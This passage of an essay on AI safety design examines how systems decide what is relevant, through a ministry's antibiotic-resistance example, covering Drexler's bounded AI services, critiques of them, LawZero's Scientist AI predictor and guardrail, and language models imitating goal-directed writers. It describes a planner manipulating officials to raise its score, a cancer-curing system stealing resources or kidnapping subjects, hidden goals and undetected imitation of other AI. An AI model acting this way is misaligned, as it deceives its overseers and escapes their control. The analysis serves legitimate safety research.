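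One remedy is relevance feedback, in which the user marks some documents as useful and the system adjusts the query to find more like them. Belkin and colleagues accepted that this improves results, but objected that it still ends with a description of an ideal document. Relevance feedback also can't help much if the first results are all about hospitals and the official never sees the feed study.

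Taylor's librarians had a better remedy, the reference interview. They tried to find out the subject, the person's motive and background, how the request related to the library's files, and what kind of answer the person would accept. One librarian told Taylor, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." Most thought the motive was critical, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it. One person asked another librarian to confirm that a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents.

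A language model can ask the same kinds of question. If it asks why the ministry wants fewer hospital prescriptions, the official might reply that resistant infections are rising. The feed study, which deserved a 0 for the original query, might now deserve a 3. The model doesn't need to want fewer infections to recognise this, because the official has supplied the purpose. But it must decide which follow-up questions are worth asking, and those can lead the official towards one answer or another. One of Taylor's librarians admitted to redefining problems to suit the available search strategy. If a database covers hospitals thoroughly but farms barely at all, a system that did the same would lead the ministry back to hospitals.

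The interview also works only if the person has some answer to "why?", such as wanting fewer resistant infections. An official who is still torn between this winter's patients and future ones can't yet say whether a study about saving lives now is more relevant than one about preserving drugs. A librarian or a language model can explain that choice clearly but can't look up the ministry's answer, because the ministry hasn't decided yet.

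## Many bounded services in place of one agent

A ministry that hasn't made up its mind can still order a survey of resistant strains, a forecast of next winter's infections and an estimate of what rapid testing would cost. None of these jobs requires a system that cares whether infections fall. The engineer Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposes that developers organise all advanced AI as bounded services like these, which he calls comprehensive AI services. In his book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he disputes the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of a single agent.

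### Services that develop other services

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. He often uses the example of translation. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would help a program translate medical papers, and it could have more knowledge of all three than any person. It would still take in one text, produce another, and stop. Training it further to translate well with less computation wouldn't lead it to work on other things, because any computation it used on them would count against it.

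No service covers everything, so new ones have to be developed as needs arise. Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and treats that as one more service. Suppose the ministry wants to predict which hospital wards will have an outbreak, which no program does yet. One system discusses the request with officials to clarify it. Others propose designs, train a model, test it and try to break it, and after its release another collects complaints for the next version. None of these systems has to modify itself. Other services built them in turn, a regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

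Agents are an optional product of this process. A client could order one, say to negotiate drug prices for a month, and the development services would build it. Drexler claims that nobody needs an all-purpose, self-improving agent, because a full range of services could do any useful job that such an agent could. He does not claim that services are safe by nature. They could build a dangerous agent for anyone who asked, and he sees "no bright line" between safe and unsafe systems.

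### Broad ability and open-ended goals

Drexler's argument rests largely on separating a system's capability from the scope of its goals. He borrows Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent system might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a system might also have only a small one, such as finishing a costing by Friday. The usual reasons for expecting an AI to gather resources or resist shutdown assume a goal with no end date. Extra computers would help a system that aimed to minimise infections for ever, but seizing them would distract a system from finishing the costing.

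Some abilities may only come from open-ended learning, and by 2019 researchers were already training agents to seek out novel experiences. Drexler argues that a system trained to be curious need not stay curious when it is used, because learning and use are separate stages in AI, unlike in people. Developers can let a system explore widely, then freeze it and give it a bounded task. He accepts that this kind of training brings its own risks.

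People then steer the collection of services by requesting them, using them and complaining about them. Developers build what people seem to want, with help from models that predict what people would approve of. Drexler expected that people would also have to define new kinds of research problem for some time. He thinks the organisations using the services may still have lasting ambitions and pursue money and power as keenly as ever.

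Demand is a good guide only when people know what they need, and the official who searched for ways to reduce hospital prescriptions did not. Drexler himself also warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may win over the best.

### Who takes the problem apart?

Suppose the ministry comes to such a collection with its original question, what to do about antibiotic resistance. No single service takes that job, so somebody has to divide it, perhaps like this:

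| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | A list of hospitals and a budget for swabs | How common each resistant strain is |
| Forecasting | The survey results and a proposed policy | Expected infections over ten years |
| Drug screening | A bacterium and a library of compounds | The compounds most likely to kill it |
| Costing | A proposed policy | What the policy would cost |
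| Drafting | The policy that officials choose | A bill and guidance for doctors |

Every row is a bounded task, but whoever wrote the table decided to include new drugs and leave out vaccines. The results may also support different choices. Forecasting might show that swabbing every patient on arrival prevents the most infections, while costing shows that it would use up the money for drug screening. Both results could be correct, and neither service estimates what a new drug in fifteen years is worth.

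The table also leaves out farms. The survey covers a list of hospitals, so nobody will test livestock. If the resistant strains are coming from farms, the only sign will be patients who arrive already carrying strains that the forecasts can't account for, and none of the five services is assigned to find out why.

People could do this work. Drexler discusses a similar case from Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system that was given the task of curing cancer and might steal resources or kidnap test subjects to do it. Drexler replies that nobody has to give the whole task to one system. Medical research already has people who allocate money, manage projects and review rival proposals, as well as regulators and patients who object. AI systems could take on much of the work while people kept oversight. He also thinks that people would have time to choose, because the quality of strategic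 decisions matters more than their speed, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options to people.

Human checks on the subtasks would cause some delay. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who guessed that such checks might hold up a cancer cure by hours or by months. The ministry could accept that, but it should worry more that its plan leaves out farms. Drexler would have it consult a model of human concerns, which learns from a large body of text what people care about and flags whatever a plan leaves out. The model would probably catch the farms, since people have written a lot about antibiotics in animal feed. It would help much less with a cause of resistance that nobody has yet worried about.

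**A planning service** could write the table for the officials, who would give it the question, a budget of $2 million and a March deadline. Drexler's model for this is engineering design. One component turns a conversation into a rough concept, another turns the concept into specifications, and the core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. The planning service's candidates would be different ways of dividing up the work on resistance. Its search would be goal-directed, but officials would assign the goal, and it would lapse in March.

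The effect of such a service depends on how developers score its advice. Suppose a farm ban would prevent 1,000 infections if the ministry adopted it, which has a 30% chance of happening, and a hospital reform would prevent 600, with a 90% chance. A planner scored on results would compare:

farm ban: 0.3 × 1,000 = 300
hospital reform: 0.9 × 600 = 540

The planner would recommend the hospital reform. It could score higher still by recommending the ban and playing down the farmers' losses until the chance of adoption rose above 54%. Drexler proposes scoring the advice on its results *if the client accepts it*. The comparison is then 1,000 against 600, and the chance of acceptance no longer affects the score, so the planner gains nothing by manipulating anyone. He would also have the planner present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, so that officials could decide for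 themselves between swabs now and drugs later.

**A standing coordinator** would run all year, moving money between services and commissioning new ones. It is the best placed of the three to notice the farms, because the unexplained arrivals would pile up in its records, and it could order swabs of pigs before any official asked for them. But it would need a standing instruction about what counts as a problem, such as keeping resistant infections down. If that instruction guides its choices month after month, the coordinator has an outcome goal, even if the services it uses are modest.

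### Tasks that resist division

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that won't divide is the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on everything else he knew. He couldn't see how one service would understand the idea while another wrote the essay. The farm problem is similar. Somebody has to connect an oddity in the admissions data with a fact about animal feed, and if the work is divided among services, none of them may see both. Ngo doesn't object to modules themselves, only to requiring that people specify them or understand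 how they fit together, because systems that learn their own internal structure have tended to do better than systems with a structure that people designed.

Ngo also doubted that combining services could stay a bounded task. An overseer that assembled services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes, to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well. The dispute would then be about how well the divided version performed.

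People might not stay in charge even if they could. Ngo argued that once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's strategy, the company has no reason to keep them, and the remaining system may receive an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more broadly that competition favours agents.

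The economist Robin Hanson mostly took Drexler's side. He thought the two camps disagreed about how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency is lost by splitting them. Companies face the same question when they decide whether to make something or buy it. They tend to keep work in-house if it has to fit closely with their main decisions or if they can't write a good contract for it, and they buy the rest. Marx expected capitalism to end in a few enormous firms, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would stay smaller than that. Hanson suspected that people who expected a single undivided AI were making a similar mistake and underestimating how much internal structure large software needs.

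His comparison is helpful, but it supports Ngo on the most important point here. The ministry could easily write a contract for 5,000 swabs but not for "tell us what we have forgotten", because it couldn't specify the result and the work would touch every other part of the plan. By Hanson's own test, deciding what is relevant is work that stays in one place, though that place could still be an office full of people.

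### One model in many roles

The 2019 report appeared shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model, and Drexler expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from substantially separate systems. Developers now build general ability first instead, by training a foundation model on a very broad range of data at great expense, and then adapt it cheaply to particular tasks. The ministry's five services could all be the same model with five sets of instructions. The few companies that can afford the initial training supply most such services.

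This has little effect on the idea of a bounded task, which depends on the assignment and not on the size of the model, but it weakens the safeguards more. Drexler wanted independent systems to compete and to criticise one another's proposals. If the planner and its critic both run on a foundation model that tends to overlook farms, the critic will probably overlook them too.

In 2023 Drexler conceded that he had pictured specialised systems, and that language models had weakened his argument that an all-purpose agent would be too complicated to build. General agents also looked easier to achieve than he had thought, since a language model can play the part of one when prompted. But he said that broad ability also makes it easier to fill narrow roles, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer.

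Two years later he predicted that specialised models would return because they are cheaper. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), he notes that the computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, since a larger model also needs more data. The computing needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion or 10,000 with 5 billion. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) also argues for directing many specialists, and compares relying on one general model to having a family doctor perform brain surgery.

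Drexler's newer picture still has a large general model at its centre, but the model specialises in coordination. He writes that it needs "wisdom about what to ask" more than encyclopaedic knowledge. This differs significantly from the report's long list of separate functions, because one component now makes most of the decisions about relevance. Drexler sees a safety advantage in limiting what the coordinator knows while giving it selective access to outside expertise. But a coordinator that has never read about animal feed is unlikely to consult an expert on it. Drexler also warns that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

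His latest account, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), gives the main choices back to people. Rival models propose plans, and people choose among them with the help of AI critics. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks, and the results lead to new plans. He compares this to the way institutions build spacecraft without any one person understanding the whole.

### What the planner at the top is told

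Systems with this structure already exist. Drexler cites Biomni, in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He also cites the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's NovelSeek, in which a group of AI agents develops new machine-learning methods for particular scientific tasks, handling every step from hypothesis to test.

In a typical system of this kind, the top-level model receives a user's request, standing instructions from the operator and a list of tools it can call. It writes a plan, sends out the pieces, reads the results and revises the plan. The model usually stays fixed during this process, and it retains nothing between calls except what the scaffold passes back. Its assigned aim therefore lasts as long as the scaffold keeps including the request in the model's input, which may be ten minutes for a literature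 search or years for a program set to run every night.

*The Resource Frame* (2025), another of Drexler's essays, describes current systems as having "responsive agency" because they apply their intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. That fits a planner that works on one request and stops. But an engineer could turn such a planner into a standing coordinator just by adding a timer and a file of notes, while keeping the same model and tools.

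Drexler asked only that a system's goals be limited in time, resources and scope, so a planning service with an assigned goal can count as goal-free in his sense. The ministry's planner qualifies if its target lapses in March, if its score doesn't depend on persuading anyone, and if training hasn't given the underlying model preferences of its own.

It also matters who orders the next plan. If officials read the March report and commission another, the long-term aim is theirs. If a program instead issues a new commission every spring, with last year's notes and the same instruction to reduce resistant infections, each assignment is bounded but the series pursues one outcome for decades, even if no component has that outcome as its goal. The aim is stored in the timer and the notes, where officials can at least read and delete it, which would be much harder with a preference inside a neural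 network. It is still an outcome goal because it shapes what the whole system does.

Keeping that decision with people will delay some discoveries. If the planner finds the unexplained arrivals in the last week of March, it can put them in the report and recommend swabbing pigs, but the swabbing starts only if an official reads that page and agrees to pay for it.

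## A disinterested predictor as a scientist

An official who reads that page will want to know how likely it is that the strains come from farms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero to build a system that would answer such questions honestly and have no stake in what happens next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented the plan for this system, called Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues described the design without equations in March 2026, and in July Bengio and colleagues published a formal case for its safety. Scientist AI is modeled on a theoretical scientist, who tries to explain existing evidence and leaves experiments to others.

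### Intelligence without goals

LawZero describes three pillars of agency: goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Each is a matter of degree. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they feared, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. Their design keeps the intelligence and, as a precaution, restricts the other two. Its central component can only return probabilities, and its training should give it no preferences. It also keeps no memory between queries, because a lasting goal has to be stored somewhere.

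They concluded that such a system would not be aware of its own situation. In an online comment, raymond d called this "a stretch", because a sufficiently powerful system is likely to form hypotheses about itself. That seems right, and the July 2026 design in effect incorporates this point by having the system predict the effects of its own answers. The case for safety now depends on the system having no preferences about those effects, however much it knows about them.

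### From text to a probability

People write to persuade, flatter and sell as well as to inform, so a model that learns to continue their text may also learn to pursue their aims. LawZero would therefore rewrite the training data before using it, a process it calls contextualization. Each record becomes either a fact or a communication act, which states only that somebody said something:

| Source | What the dataset records | Kind |
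|---|---|---|
| Laboratory culture | Strain K survived colistin in this test | Fact |
| Press release | A farmers' union stated in 2025 that animal feed does not affect patients | Communication act |
| Journal article | The article's authors claimed in 2024 that strain K spreads from pigs | Communication act |

Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. The union's statement about feed may be wrong, so it is rewritten to record only that the union issued it. The July paper lists the requirements for this rewriting but gives no finished algorithm.

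LawZero then trains a neural network, the Predictor, on the rewritten data. Given a context x and a statement y, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which sets the probabilities before any data come in. It favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to state it. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner with that prior would believe after seeing all the data. It averages the predictions of rival theories, weighted by how probable each theory is given the data. Suppose the data leave a 60% chance that the strains come from farms and a 40% chance that they come from hospitals. A ban on farm antibiotics has an 80% chance of cutting infections in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. The overall probability that the ban cuts infections is then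 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

The dataset rarely contains the truth about a contested claim, so the Predictor has to learn about it indirectly. When a record reports a claim, the system must consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation for why someone made it, alongside others such as a farmers' union's wish to avoid a ban. Users can then ask whether feed affects patients, rather than only what the union would say. Bengio (2025) presents this in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* as a partial answer to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it really believes. The system might withhold something it has worked out, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be trustworthy.

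Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers cause in the world. If two versions fit the data equally well, but officials who tried one of them prevented more infections, the engineers may not keep that version for that reason. The rule excludes good consequences as well as bad ones, because selecting a system for saving lives also selects it for steering officials. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, and a later training run can include records of subsequent events as ordinary data.

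Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails on every future coin toss. Training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here ν is the probability that a training step leads from one Predictor to the next. In the toy example, a marker moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the published forecast. A Predictor with left-right symmetry cannot steer the marker towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which is unchanged when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not settle.

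### What the scaffold releases

Publishing a forecast can change the event it is about. The 2025 plan proposed asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, as a counterfactual oracle does. Critics objected that people want forecasts of the world in which they do read the answer. The July design looks for an answer q that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

The expression do(Q̃ = q) means "if the system released q". Suppose officials take precautions when they read a forecast, so that the chance of an outbreak is 0.8 − 0.5q. The scaffold should then release about 0.53, the only forecast that would still be accurate after officials responded to it. Sometimes several forecasts would meet this condition, and the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. That is a preference about outcomes, but it is written in code that people can read.

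The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. The July paper's rule is to withhold an answer if

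logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = noprediction)) ≥ α

H is a harm the designers specified, c is the context, α is a threshold, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the risk were 30% with an answer and 1% without one, the difference in logits would be −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75. The comparison assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which the paper acknowledges is not always true. A ministry might well do more harm during an outbreak without a forecast than with one.

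### The safety bound

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would, on LawZero's argument, have no goals of its own. Real training stops short of that, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

νₜ{Q : Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

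The probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t is at most R_shell times C_bad. Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million.

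They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. For example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to miss the danger 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. This figure is only an illustration, because a single network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent and the theorem doesn't assume that they are. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't directly push towards the dangerous Predictors.

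The proof takes only a few lines, so most of the argument rests on its assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error.
- Training does not greatly increase their share at any level.
- No training signal depends on the consequences of the answers.
- Nobody has built a harmful aim into the prior or the choice of data.

The guardrail must also work well enough when the Predictor is perfect. Researchers cannot compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. They could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that R_shell is small.

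LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explicitly limits its argument to hidden goals in the Predictor. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems built around the Predictor. It also doesn't address relevance. A Predictor could meet the bound and give the ministry perfect probabilities about hospitals even if nobody ever asked it about farms.

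### Choosing what to consider

Suppose the officials ask how likely resistant infections are to fall next year if hospital doctors prescribe a fifth less. The Predictor can give a quick estimate, or it can use a second component, which the July paper calls the Explainer and the March paper calls the generator. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the generator "directs attention to relevant features of the world".

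If the Explainer proposes z, "most of the strains come from farms", the calculation is

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(¬z | x) · Q(y | x, ¬z)

If z has a 70% chance of being true, and the chance of a fall is 20% if z is true and 80% if it is false, the overall probability of a fall is 0.38. This is the law of total probability again, and it holds for any statement, including one about the phase of the moon. An ideal reasoner would reach 0.38 whichever statement it considered, since it would already have taken the farms into account. A real network might have guessed 0.7 because it missed the connection. Considering the farms would correct that guess, but considering the moon would not. In this design, a statement is relevant to a query if considering it brings the network's estimate closer to the posterior.

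This handles one of the four relevance decisions well. The 2025 plan suggests training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in a particular answer. This search is goal-directed, but its goal is a better answer to the official's question, and it needs no preference about whether infections fall. It is less certain whether the approach works at scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular domains.

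Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator needn't be neutral, because the estimator, their name for the Predictor, checks its proposals. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier uses advice from a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The comparison works well for false statements but less well for omissions. A generator biased towards hospitals could propose a dozen true statements about wards, and the estimator would rightly approve them all, even though none mentioned the farms. The requirement to consider the truth of reported claims provides some protection, since many people have made claims about farms.

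Even an unbiased generator can miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for them to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess from the terrain where other peaks may be, but can't be sure of having found them all. They suggest supplying every theory that scientists have already proposed. Like Drexler's model of human concerns, this would probably include the farms but not a cause that nobody has thought of.

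Limited computing power also influences which theories the system uses. Quantum physics applies to bacteria, but nobody could use it to calculate how an infection spreads through a hospital. The system would favour biological theories, which are less general but give usable answers with a reasonable amount of computation. The designers' choice of domains to emphasise in training therefore affects which theories do well, even before anyone decides how to weight individual queries.

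### Where the questions come from

The Explainer needs a query. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the estimator cannot by itself think of insightful questions or identify meaningless ones. They describe these abilities as missing affordances, not missing goals, and rely on the generator to provide them. But they don't explain what makes one question more insightful than another. Once there is a query, the system can test whether a further question improves the answer. Before that, it can be just as accurate by counting the tiles on a ward floor as by finding out whether patients arrive with strain K.

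One of their footnotes considers two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist might look for an experiment to separate them, but the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both. Suppose the farm theory implies that a hospital reform will certainly fail, the hospital theory implies that it will certainly work, and the two are equally probable. The system's answer is then 50%. It would also be 50% if each theory gave the reform an even chance, but swabbing some pigs could resolve the uncertainty only in the first case. The system can display the competing explanations, but an official has to decide whether it is worth finding out which is right. The 2025 plan does include a component that proposes informative experiments for people to carry out, which raises the separate problem of how to choose among them.

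LawZero intends this division of labour, in which people mostly make the first decision about what is relevant. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the questions and interests that affect human life rightly shape human science, and they don't want human scientists to copy the machine's detachment.

People's questions also determine where the Predictor is accurate. The July paper assumes that

λₙ({(x, y) : |Qₜ(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δₜ}) → 0

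λₙ is the distribution of queries that the system receives in use, and δₜ is an error margin that shrinks to zero as training continues. In words, the share of incoming queries with an error above the margin falls to zero. From this the paper proves that confident mistakes become rare. A typical confident mistake would be an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

If one query in a million is about livestock, the Predictor could get all of them badly wrong and still be accurate on 99.9999% of what people ask. Enough training would eventually correct its answers to any question with a fixed chance of coming up, but the ministry's Predictor will have had only finite training. Open-ended problems make this worse, because the questions change as people learn. When the officials turn from hospitals to farms, they may leave the range of queries on which it has been reliable. Bengio and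 colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to queries about the specified harm, however rarely users ask them. They have no similar rule for other neglected questions, and it's hard to see how anyone could write one without knowing which questions people are neglecting.

### Search and tools outside the Predictor

In Appendix C.1 of the July paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI system must actively gather information, run experiments and ask targeted questions. They reply that other parts of the system, or people, can do this while the Predictor stays non-agentic. The scaffold could search databases or run simulations according to "explicit, audited criteria". New documents would go through contextualization before reaching the Predictor. If a learned component chose which tools to call, its designers should define success as improving J, not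 as any effect in the world. J is the training objective that measures the Predictor's distance from the posterior.

This works reasonably well once somebody has fixed the query. A component that chooses tools could learn that simulating hospital wards improves forecasts of infections and that converting currencies doesn't. But J, taken literally, measures the distance from the posterior on data the system already has. A simulation can reduce that distance, whereas a new survey of farms changes the best answer. Scoring on J alone would reward calculation but give no clear reason to look up a new fact. LawZero could also reward reductions in uncertainty, but somebody would have to specify which uncertainties matter.

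The scaffold's criteria could do that. A rule to investigate any unexplained rise in infections might well lead to the farms, but if it ran all year, it would give the whole system a standing goal, like the standing coordinator's. The July paper accepts that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. Bengio explains in his talk how a scaffold can turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal. He is less worried by this than by hidden goals, because people would have chosen it knowingly. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions.

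Critics have also suggested that someone who asks how to cure cancer could receive a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so the plan would have to come from a person, the Explainer or another system. The guardrail could then reject the plan, but only if the designers' definition of harm covered the danger.

The guardrail is also the use LawZero can best defend. Bengio acknowledged to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding agents with goals, and said that a non-agentic predictor could improve the monitors that companies already use on them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The agent has already chosen what to work on, and the designers have chosen which harms count. The Predictor still has to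 work out which features of the patch matter, but unlike the ministry, it starts with a definite question.

### Learning causes without experiments

Some critics argue that a system which never acts cannot learn what causes what, because the same correlation can fit several causal stories. Suppose that farms which use more antibiotics also have more of strain K. The drugs may be encouraging the strain, or the strain may be making animals ill and leading farmers to use more drugs. Both stories can fit the survey results equally well. If the Predictor starts by giving each story a 50% chance, it will still do so after a million more records of the same kind. If banning the drugs would cut infections by 30% in the first story and not at all in the second, the expected cut remains 15%.

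The critics are right about data of that kind. The July paper notes that its framework can't distinguish some causal models, such as one where an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one where the reverse is true. But the Predictor would learn from more than surveys. Its causal models must respect the order of events, so the second story becomes less plausible if the drugs consistently came first, although crowded barns might still explain both. The dataset also includes the results of past experiments. Suppose one region banned the drugs in a trial and infections fell, a result with an 80% chance in the first story and a 10% chance in the second. The odds would move from 1:1 to 8:1, and the expected cut would rise from 15% to about 27%.

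The Predictor would have learned about a cause without intervening, much as a doctor does by reading about a trial. It could also combine that trial with genetic data from another country and reach a conclusion nobody had drawn before, so it would do more than index what people already know. But it would still depend on somebody running the right experiment. The July paper covers this by requiring that, as the dataset grows, the information it holds about the true causal model approaches all that observable events could provide. The Predictor can't make that happen by itself. If people keep counting infections in hospitals and nobody tries taking the drugs away from the pigs, the forecast will stay at 15%.

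## Predictors that imitate people who have goals

Someone has to think of the pigs before anyone can run that trial. Many people already have, and most of them wrote about it because they wanted something. Vets wanted healthy animals, campaigners wanted a ban, and farmers wanted to avoid one. A model trained to continue their writing might pick up their sense of what matters along with their facts. It would then get relevance from what people with goals found worth saying, and might need no goals of its own.

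Suppose a language model has to continue a researcher's notes that end, "Strain K in 14 of 60 patients on arrival. None in hospital in the past year. Next, find out". The model will predict the next words much better if it represents the researcher's goal than if it knows only which words are common in English. Someone tracing the source of the strain will probably want to know where the patients work, while someone planning beds will want to know how long they stayed. Training scores the model only on how accurately it predicts the words that came next, but predicting them well depends on inferring the writer's aims.

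### Working out what a writer is after

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing as a chain: a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces text. The model sees only the text and has to reason backwards. In simplified form, its prediction of the next sentence s after a text t is

P(s | t) = Σ_w P(w | t) · P(s | w, t)

where w runs over the kinds of people who might be writing. Suppose the writer is equally likely to be a hospital pharmacist or a drug company's strategist, and then uses the phrase "ward stock", which pharmacists use 19 times as often. The probability of a pharmacist rises to 95%. If pharmacists would mention penicillin allergies next 30% of the time and strategists 2%, the model should expect that topic with a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 29%.

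Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they conflicted. Each article listed ten statements that its unnamed author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles. By the fifth item in an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type of text 89% of the time. The network's articles contradicted one another, so it had no consistent beliefs of its own.

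For larger models, Andreas cites a test of questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Andreas claimed only that models captured narrow slices of people's beliefs and goals, and models have improved greatly since. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, before it was trained as an assistant. The model completed a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. In the completion, he gives her a lukewarm reference.

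### Simulators and their characters

If one network can write as anybody, it is unclear whose goals its text expresses. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes that the network is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and that the characters it produces are simulacra. The laws of physics similarly apply to both people and rocks but have no goals. According to janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's power. The same model could write for both the farmers' union and the campaigners. A character can also vanish when the scene changes, and training gives the network no reason to prevent that.

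In janus's view, a text predictor is neither an oracle nor a tool, though people can use it as either. It gives realistic answers, including realistic mistakes, whereas an oracle should give true ones. It can also take its own output as input and so write its own next question. A ministry with an open-ended problem could therefore have the model continue the notes of a careful investigation, in which each finding suggests what to look at next. A premature answer, however, can turn everything after it into rationalisation. If the first page blames hospital prescribing, the rest will probably be a defence of that conclusion.

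*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of 20 questions to illustrate that a chatbot doesn't commit to a single role. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Its role is similarly a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows the range. An official who asks vaguely about resistance may therefore get a doctor's priorities one time and an economist's another.

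*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes deliberately choosing which character the model imitates and in what situation. It compares training data to the output of cameras pointed at the world. A prompt adds one more observation, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. For example, operators could supply the start of a researcher's project and ask what a camera would show a year later. The model would also have to represent the researcher's surroundings, because what people write depends on what happens around them. One danger is that the model may predict that another AI system wrote the requested text and then imitate that system, possibly without anyone noticing.

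### The pharmacist and the strategist

Suppose the ministry gives one model two openings. One is a hospital pharmacist's note to colleagues and the other is a strategist's memo to the board of a drug company. Both begin by reporting that strain K now causes 12% of the region's bloodstream infections. The continuations might use the same background facts like this:

| Fact | In the pharmacist's note | In the strategist's memo |
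|---|---|---|
| Colistin can damage the kidneys | Some patients need a different dose or drug | A safer rival could sell well |
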